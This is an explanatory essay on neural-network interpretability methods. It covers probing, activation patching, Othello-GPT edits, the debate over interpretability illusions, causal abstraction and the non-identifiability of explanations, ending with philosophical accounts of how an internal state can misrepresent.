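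The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. The deletion removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and removing 738 at random did nearly as much harm. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This restored word prediction fully or nearly fully for the other properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the deletion had removed other information too.

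The negative result also has limits. It concerns the last stage of the network, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, though only by 0.8 and 1.5 points from a normal level of 57.7%. The method also deletes only what linear classifiers can find. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe can still recover a property afterwards, and that the method makes linear probes as uncertain as possible, when the ablate condition requires only a smaller increase in uncertainty. This makes the method more likely to disturb other properties.

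### Othello-GPT: editing the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "E3, D3", without giving it the board or the rules.

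After training on 20 million random games, the model made an illegal move its top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than 26.7% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the seventh of the model's eight layers, compared with 26.2% for the random network. This is better evidence than most probes provide, because the board is harder to decode from the moves or from a random network. But it doesn't show that the model uses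 this information to choose a move.

To test this, Li and colleagues edited one square at a time. Suppose the probe reads the disc on E6 as white. They calculated how to change the activation so that the probe would read it as black, using the update

x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where x is the activation, p the probe, B′ the board with a black disc on E6, L the loss that measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α the size of each step. In training a probe, one adjusts the probe to fit the activations, and here they adjusted the activation to fit the board they wanted. They did this at the most recent move, from a chosen layer up to the last one. Editing a single layer was unlikely to work because later layers also draw on earlier moves, which still imply the original board.

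Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. Li and colleagues compared the model's predictions after the edit with the legal moves on the edited board, using its predictions without the edit as a baseline. The new predictions followed the edited board, so the researchers concluded that the board information has a causal role in the model's choice of moves.

This is the clearest positive case in the field because the expected change is so specific. An edit that merely damaged the activation would produce illegal moves at random, and we would not expect it to produce the legal moves of a different position. The edit was also calculated from the probe alone, without regard to the model's predicted moves. The experiment does not fully satisfy Harding's conditions, since it relied on one kind of probe and the edit could have disturbed other information. Still, most such disturbances would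 make the predictions fit the edited board less well.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found, using the same trained weights, that linear probes work after all if they look for "my disc" and "my opponent's disc" instead of black and white. The players alternate, so a black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its direction after every move, while a probe with a hidden layer can take into account whose turn it is. The nonlinear probes had found the right information, but their labels did not match how the model stores it. With the new labels, adding vectors to the activations was enough to edit the model's representation of the board.

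Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and found that different models' features were highly similar. This suggests that board-like features are not peculiar to one small network, but the evidence that a model uses them still comes from editing its activations.

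### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

The edits to Othello-GPT show that the model uses a certain kind of information. Researchers have often also concluded from successful edits that the model stores the information in the place they edited.

Researchers use causal tracing, a form of patching, to locate facts. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowered this to 0.001. The researcher then reruns the noisy prompt but restores the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. If this raised the probability to 0.5, it would recover (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 54%, of the lost probability. Tracing on many facts pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers. This motivated an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one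 such MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ROME works best where tracing locates a fact, using 652 facts known to the 28-layer model GPT-J. At layer 6, ROME achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the probability of the false answer, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But tracing located many of the facts far from layer 6. The correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and edit success there was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

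Edits that nearly always succeed leave little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and used three other editing methods. Tracing did best on a task they designed to resemble it, in which the editor had to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the prompt. Across these further experiments, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

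Causal tracing tests which activations carry a fact during a normal run, while editing tests where a change of weights can override it. Hase and colleagues therefore do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Since information accumulates across layers, an edit at one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so.

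*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) repeats an experiment in which researchers edited the outputs of attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step, in a small chatbot called Alpaca-7B. They used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 heads, then steered those heads to make its answers more truthful. This worked much better than steering 16 random heads, which suggests that the chosen heads are special.

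In the first comparison, each head's steering vector was the difference between its average activations on truthful and untruthful answers. The researchers then replaced these vectors with edits optimised to make truthful answers more likely. With these edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model for truthfulness, but random sets of 16 often did just as well. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were also as effective, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The chosen heads may have done better in the first comparison because of how the researchers made the vectors, since a head whose activations barely separate truthful from untruthful answers gives a noisy average difference.

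Many places in a model can influence its output, so a search for an edit that produces the desired output will succeed in many of them. Finding such an edit is therefore poor evidence that the model normally stores anything there. This objection applies less to the Othello edits, because the probe determined them in advance. Even so, they are stronger evidence that the model uses board information than they are of which layer holds that information.

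### A patch that creates its own pathway

Makelov and colleagues found that a successful patch can mislead about use as well as location. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x from input to output by way of three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Changing the second would change the output, but it is zero for every input. Only the third carries x through the network.

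Suppose the network is running on x = 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run on x = 5. The hidden units hold (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching the first gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching the second replaces 0 with 0, so the output also stays at 1.

Now the researcher patches along the sum of the first two units, the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two runs lie at 1/√2 and 5/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as when the researcher patches the unit that normally determines the output. Along v, the two runs differ only because of the first unit, but the patch turns part of that difference into activity in the second unit, which is never active in normal use.

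Large models have a lot of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations don't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for misleading directions in these activations using sentences that mention Mary and John together and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads signal which name occurs twice and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little.

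They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from research on causal abstraction that looks for a direction along which patching has the desired effect. They took the patch from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, intending to make the model answer "John". The table shows how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell, measured in log-odds. A fall of 100% means that, on average, the preference has disappeared.

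| Patch | Fall in preference (%) | Answers changed to "John" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP, all hidden activations | −8 | 0.0 |
| Layer 8 MLP, direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream after layer 8, whole vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream, direction found by DAS | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

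Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole MLP activation had almost none. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read. For the direction in the residual stream, removing the part that the name-copying heads cannot read made little difference. Makelov and colleagues then found a direction with an even larger effect in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the effect did not depend on anything the MLP had learned.

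The same mechanism may explain why ROME works in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as changing the activations along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the change lost almost all its effect. Such an edit can put a new answer into a layer that never stored the old one.

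### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test of removing the disconnected part to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because changing the second and third units in that proportion doesn't change the output. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using that vector to patch from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

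The size of this failure depends on whether one stretches the direction to length one before patching. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of that length, and if one first stretches (0, 0.4, 0.2), the patch gives 5 again. The test still fails in the toy network, because removing the misleading direction's disconnected part also leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1), so that direction passes too after stretching. Without stretching, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and does better than the correct one. Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot identify the correct direction in this example.

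They also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. In their view, a patch that changes only 4.2% of answers does not identify any relevant structure, however much it changes the log-odds. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the model's preference for "Mary" by about half without changing its answer. They also criticised another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, because a direction fitted to one pair may not work for any other.

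Their deeper objection is that the network can be described in more than one way. The toy network computes x, which can also be written as x − x + x, where two copies cancel and one remains. Described this way, the patch reveals a real copy of x that another copy normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the correct one, but argued that attention heads and MLPs are natural boundaries in a real model, and that exact cancellation in nearly every MLP would be a strange coincidence.

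Both sides accept the arithmetic and expect such directions to be common. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, patching changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. There is still a limit to what a single successful patch can show. In the toy network, the patch sets the second unit to 2, a value that no input produces. The result shows what the network would do in that state, but not what it does in the states it actually reaches. If the same effect appears with random weights, that is good evidence that the direction reflects the search more than the model.

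Makelov and colleagues recommend looking in the residual stream, since every update at a token passes through it, and checking which components write to a direction and which read from it. Wu and colleagues insist on testing with examples not used in the search and counting how many answers change. The recommendations are compatible, and the direction in the residual stream did well on both groups' measures.

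### Backup pathways

Patches can also miss a component that matters. Suppose one attention head normally writes "Paris" into the residual stream, and a second head does so only if "Paris" is not there yet. Ablating either head alone doesn't change the output, because the second head takes over when the first is ablated and is inactive otherwise. A researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither contributes to the answer, although the model fails if both are ablated.

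This happens in real models. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which ablating a component of a large language model activated later components that are ordinarily dormant. GPT-2 Small also has backup heads for the sentences about Mary and John, and they act somewhat like the name-copying heads. Something similar probably explains why Li and colleagues had to edit Othello-GPT at several layers in a row, since the layers after an edit partly restored the original board.

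A component can also seem irrelevant because it contributes only a small part of an effect. Wu and colleagues patched the attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 one at a time, and patching a single head never changed an answer. Patching the two most important heads together changed fewer than 20% of answers, while patching the combined output of all the heads changed about 48%.

Amnesic probing is less prone to this problem than most ablations because the edited activations went straight to the word-prediction layer, so no later attention head could make up for the loss. For edits in earlier layers, Harding suggests checking the effect on the next layer as well as the final output. One can convert each layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last, and see whether the prediction changes before later layers compensate for the edit. Causal tracing avoids part of the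 problem by restoring activations instead of removing them, so a component can show an effect even if another could have replaced it. Ablating components together addresses the problem directly, but a model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads, and testing pairs may not be enough because a backup head may itself have a backup.

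## Being the only account that fits: when several explanations pass the same test

Probing and patching can show that a model contains some information and that changing this information affects the model's behavior, but several accounts of what the model computes may predict the same results. To compare these accounts, researchers write each one as a small algorithm, make the same change in the algorithm and in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. More than one algorithm can pass this demanding test on the same network.

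### Making the same change in an algorithm and a network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that takes in three numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs a + b + c. A person might add the first two numbers and then the third. The hypothesis that the network does so too consists of an algorithm,

s = a + b

output = s + c

and a location L in the network where the value of s should be.

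For the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes s = 3 and outputs 6. For (4, 5, 6), it computes s = 9. If we replace s = 3 with s = 9 in the first run, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by saving the activation at L during the run on (4, 5, 6) and patching it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12, although neither input adds up to 12.

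If network and algorithm agree after every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly predicts the effect of changing the parts it describes. In practice, researchers test a sample of input pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines as the proportion of pairs for which the two outputs agree.

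A probe might also be able to read c from the activations at L. Geiger and colleagues point out that this would not count against the hypothesis, because a swap that carries over only a + b shows that the network does not use L as its source for c.

But one swap is not enough. The table shows what the network would output for (1, 2, 3) after swaps with two other inputs, depending on what L stores.

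| What L stores | Output after swap with (4, 5, 6) | Output after swap with (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The first swap can't distinguish the three partial sums because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), but the second swap can. A network that stored b + c would give the output predicted by the a + b hypothesis only when a and c change by the same amount between the two inputs, which happens in about 7% of randomly chosen pairs. A high score over many varied pairs would therefore rule out b + c.

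Results from real networks can be less clear. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested hypotheses like these on GPT-2 Small, using sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. In layers 5 to 11, all three partial sums had intermediate accuracy, which suggests that the network does not move between stages of the calculation in discrete steps.

A network may also spread a stored value over many neurons that store other things too. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS, the search method that Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2. DAS searches for such spread-out values by rotating the space of activations. It adjusts the rotation, without changing the network, until swaps along a few of the new axes produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The rotation is an example of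 an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into coordinates that match the algorithm's variables.

### How Llama keeps track of what characters believe

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. The researchers wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container, and asked the model what one of them believes a container holds. The correct answer was "unknown" if the character had no way of knowing. The model answered 95.7% of the questions correctly when neither character could see what the other did, and 99% when the story stated who could see whom. The researchers analysed only the stories the model got right.

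A model reads a story in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and it must say what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues hypothesised that the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the last token of the prompt, it would use these labels to work out that the answer is the second drink, and only then fetch the word "coffee".

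To test this, they used a second story with the order reversed, so that Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle. The right answer is "tea", the first drink. They patched the last token's activation from this story into the run on the original story. If the activation holds the label "first", the model should retrieve the first drink of the original story and answer "beer". If it already holds the retrieved word, the model should answer "tea". If it holds nothing relevant, the answer should remain "coffee".

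Across 80 samples, patches between layers 34 and 52 almost always produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 almost always produced "tea". "Beer" is not the right answer to either story, so these results rule out the simpler account that the last token carries the answer itself from the start. Patching only 20 of the activation's 8,192 dimensions was enough for the label, and patching 33 was enough for the word.

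Prakash and colleagues then studied stories that state whether one character can see the other. Patching the sentence that states this changed the model's answer between layers 10 and 23, and patching the later tokens changed it after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did. They had expected this because they believed the model makes two copies of a label and later matches them, so changing only one copy breaks the match.

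These predictions are specific enough to exclude many rival explanations, but not all. Each story has only two drinks, so the label "second" could equally mean "last", and distinguishing the two would require a story with three drinks. Prakash and colleagues also could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves when one character can see another. They suspect that it is the label of the character being watched, but finding where the information was and what it did was not enough to establish what it represented.

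### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation. They studied networks small enough to check every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logical steps, for example

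(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas always give the same output but compute different things along the way.

Researchers often begin by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in total.

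Numbers this high are possible because a neuron's activation can take many values, while a logic gate's output can take only two. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1, or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only those above 1.5. Each choice limits how we can interpret the next layer, but often more than one combination of choices works.

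Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for its intermediate steps in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of matching them to groups of neurons, each with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms had perfect matches in the same network.

Larger networks had more explanations that passed the same test. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation when the search began with algorithms, and none did when it began with circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

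These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons run the algorithm, and a network with redundant parts might run it in both places. But redundancy cannot explain why two different algorithms both matched the network perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Simplicity did not single out one candidate in these experiments, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise good explanation.

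The networks are tiny, and nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large models might differ, but argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why the problem would disappear.

### Matching an algorithm to almost any network

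In the XOR network, the tests were too weak to decide between explanations. They become much weaker if the researcher may use any alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
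2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has room for each step of the algorithm, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second assumption for transformers. The third assumption can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that real language models can produce practically all outputs.

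The adding network shows why the theorem holds. Suppose it never computes a + b as a separate step. Its activation for (1, 2, 3) still differs from its activation for every other input, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, set one coordinate to 3, the value of a + b, and use the remaining coordinates to encode which input it was. The researcher then replaces the 3 with 9. No input produces this combination of coordinates, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation. By the third assumption, one of these makes the later layers output 12, and the map can use that one. The swap succeeds for every pair of inputs, even though the map, rather than the network, computed a + b.

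The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The most flexible maps were reversible neural networks. The task was to complete sentences like the earlier ones about Mary and John. The algorithm finds which name is repeated and then chooses the other.

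Flexible maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly with the model's performance.

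In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, rotations matched the algorithm's intermediate steps well in the first two layers and much worse in the third, which suggested that the information was in the early layers. With flexible maps, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the information was. Flexible maps also reached over 80% on a version of the network with random weights.

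Some matches were hard to find. For an algorithm that stores the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50% even with the flexible maps. A map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not the full training set of 1.28 million, so it was probably too small to represent the complicated function that the theorem requires.

This revives the dispute about how powerful a probe should be. A rotation may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, but a more flexible map may perform the computation itself instead of finding it in the network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be, and call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

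### Four ways to get an explanation wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems that people often treat as one.

Estimation error comes from limited data and chance. It can mean that a different sample of sentences or another random seed would have given a different explanation, or that the researcher tested hundreds of places in the model without correcting for the number of tests. Standard statistical methods can deal with both problems.

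Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as with the linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR network.

The last problem is that researchers sometimes claim something other than what they measured. For example, a probe's ability to read the tense of a verb from a network doesn't show that the network computes the tense. The finding that a random BERT model's activations seemed to predict the sentiment of film reviews involved both this problem and estimation error. Comparison with random networks exposes many such cases.

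The paper considers non-identifiability the most serious of the four, because collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Repeating the swap between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) a thousand times would never show which partial sum the network stores. To make this precise, the paper describes an explanation e by how well it answers a set of questions about the network:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

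where D measures the error. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest L among those the researcher is willing to consider. Interchange-intervention accuracy is a special case, equal to 1 − L when the questions are swaps and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. If some explanations answer every question perfectly, adding questions can only reduce their number. The swap with (4, 7, 9) did this when it cut three candidates down to one.

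Several explanations can pass the same test for two reasons. The first is underspecification, where the researcher allows so many kinds of explanation that some will fit by luck, as with a large probe. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds. The second is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, like the attention heads that take over when a researcher ablates another head. In that case, the researcher has to test the network further, for instance by ablating the pathways separately and together.

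The paper associates underspecification mainly with probes and similar predictive methods, and overdetermination mainly with causal ones. Sutter and colleagues' result doesn't fit this division neatly. Their method is causal, but the problem comes from too much freedom in the maps, so the remedy for underspecification seems right. Neither remedy is certain to work, because two pathways can mirror each other so exactly that neither is simpler by any measure.

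### What observations, interventions and counterfactuals support

How far a researcher must rule out other explanations depends on the claim. Joshi and colleagues sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level ladder. Evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher one. The table applies the ladder to the adding network.

| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
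|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A probe reads a + b from L | a + b is decodable from L | The network uses a + b from L |
| Intervention | On average over many pairs, swaps at L change the output as predicted | Changing L has this effect on inputs like those tested | L is the only place that matters |
| Counterfactual | For this run on (1, 2, 3), a 9 at L would have made the output 12 | The change would have altered this particular answer | The same is true of other inputs |

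According to Joshi and colleagues, the counterfactual level is hard to reach in a neural network because the researcher must specify what stays fixed. This is true even though a researcher can run the same prompt twice, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. For example, if an ablated attention head has a backup, whether the output would have been different without the head depends on whether the backup is allowed to compensate.

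A successful patch shows that changing a component is sufficient to change the output, but not that the component was necessary for the original output or that no other component would have done as well. It therefore doesn't prove that the component is the mechanism behind a behaviour, though people often read it that way. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, by restoring the component's activation in a damaged run and by damaging it in a normal one. Even if both tests succeed, they don't show that the component is the only one that would pass them.

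A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typical cases were probing results described with causal verbs and patching results described as finding "the" circuit. The figure depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", which some researchers may use only out of habit, so it measures how easily readers could be misled more than how often researchers were wrong.

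### How to choose between explanations that fit

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones such as rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, partly justify this restriction by arguing that later parts of a network can easily read information stored in linear form. They also know of no pretrained large language model that stores one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables this way. They encode each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, and a rotation cannot separate the two. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of it.

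A better reply is to require that the explanation hold for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues first tested their maps on new sentences containing names that also occurred in training. When they tested with names that had not occurred in training, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random network. For the trained network, the flexible map still worked perfectly and the rotation still worked fairly well. This is the best evidence so far that one can distinguish matches guaranteed by the theorem from matches that reflect something the network has learned.

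Geiger, Harding and Icard connect this with an old philosophical problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical states and the steps of a program is allowed, almost any object runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept a version of this: a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But most of these implementations explain very little. If a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, we explain this by a general method of comparison because we expect the child to succeed with new pictures too. A map made to fit a fixed list of inputs gives us no basis for predicting what the network will do with a new one.

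This reply helps only if there are new inputs to try. Apart from small amounts of noise, the XOR network has only four inputs, and both algorithms match it on all of them. Two accounts of a language model could likewise agree on every sentence anyone thinks to test.

The remaining option is to stop looking for a single true explanation. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks might also be acceptable if they help people predict and control a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the same view but adds that once a researcher has fixed the questions and the permitted explanations, it is a matter of fact which explanations answer those questions best. If several do equally well, the researcher should report all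 of them.

Joshi and colleagues object that judging explanations by their usefulness does not avoid the problem. An explanation's success on a test task is a reason to expect success elsewhere only if the evidence rules out explanations that would pass the same test but fail elsewhere. Anyone trying to find the network's true algorithm needs the same kind of evidence.

Rival explanations matter to the claim that a state represents a fact only when they disagree about what the state stands for, as with the verdict and pairing directions in the imaginary model, which give the same reading for Paris but not for Bissau. Two explanations may disagree about which neurons store the location of Bissau and still agree that the model places it in Congo.

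## Being wrong: what makes an internal state false

To call a model wrong about Bissau, a researcher has to know what its internal state represents. A state that represents Bissau's location is false if it places the city in Congo, but a state that represents whatever causes it cannot be false. Philosophers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they tried to explain how a physical state, such as a pattern of firing neurons, can be about something and still be mistaken.

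### The disjunction problem

Imagine seeing a cow through a window at night and taking it for a horse. An image network might make the same mistake. Suppose it has a state, H, that is active for pictures of horses and for pictures of cows at night. It seems natural to say that H means "horse" and is mistaken about the cow. But if meaning is just correlation, the following argument rules this out:

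1. A state means whatever its activity correlates with.
2. H is active when a picture shows a horse or a cow at night, and at no other time.
3. So H means "horse or cow at night".
4. A state is mistaken only if it is active when the thing it means is absent.
5. Whenever H is active, the picture shows a horse or a cow at night.
6. So H is never mistaken.

The same argument applies to any other error. If H also responds to donkeys in fog, then its meaning includes them, and responding to them is not a mistake either. Premises 2 and 5 only describe H, and premise 4 is hard to deny, so anyone who wants to call H mistaken must give up premise 1.

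Interpretability researchers rarely state premise 1, but they rely on it when they name a state after the label it fits best. Suppose that 480 of 1,000 pictures show horses, 20 show cows at night, and 500 show neither. H is active on all the pictures of horses and cows at night, and on no others. Its mutual information is 0.88 bits with the label "horse" and 1 bit with "horse or cow at night". A researcher who always chooses the most informative label will therefore choose one on which the state makes no mistakes.

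Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the problem against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models of different kinds develop similar internal structures because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from checking whether two models place the same pairs of inputs close together. Landau and Keren object that this similarity can't determine what a state represents or separate accurate states from errors. For example, two models that both grouped cows at night with horses would match perfectly. The paper also cites Gröger and colleagues, who show that chance matches become more common as models grow and that many of the reported similarities disappear after correcting for this.

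### From causes to functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern debate to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. If Judy and Trudy are identical twins, a photograph of Judy resembles both equally, but it is a picture of Judy because she helped to cause it. Stampe and others hoped that causes could also explain what thoughts are about. In 1981, Fred Dretske based a theory on information instead. In the later form of his theory, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and is certain to hold given the state and suitable background conditions. False indication is therefore impossible, since smoke doesn't indicate fire when there is no fire.

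Jerry Fodor gave the difficulty its best-known form in 1984. One reply is to count only what causes H under normal conditions, such as daylight, when nobody mistakes a cow for a horse. Fodor objected that H might then mean "horse in daylight", and that even if it means "horse" by day, we still need a reason to think it means the same at night. Limiting the conditions to daylight also doesn't exclude intermediate causes, such as the horse's image on the retina, which activates H as reliably as the horse does. In 1987, Fodor proposed that cows at night activate H only because horses do, and not the other way round, so H means "horse".

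In 1986 Dretske turned to functions, proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating and can fail at this as a heart can fail to pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) recounts the example that made him doubt this first version. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them toward magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, which they need to survive. A person with a bar magnet can lead them upward to their death. The bacteria's magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate sediment without oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured both, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

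In his revised answer, Dretske said a creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing, so that its state could not represent any fixed list of nearby cues. Philosophers still disagree about whether this works. The same problem arises for language models, which learn about cities from sentences about cities.

Ruth Millikan's account, first published in 1984, gives a larger role to the mechanisms that use a state. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is the heart's function even after it stops beating. Millikan applies the same reasoning to representations, which one mechanism produces and another responds to. On her account, a representation means what had to be true on the past occasions when the responding mechanism did its job and so survived.

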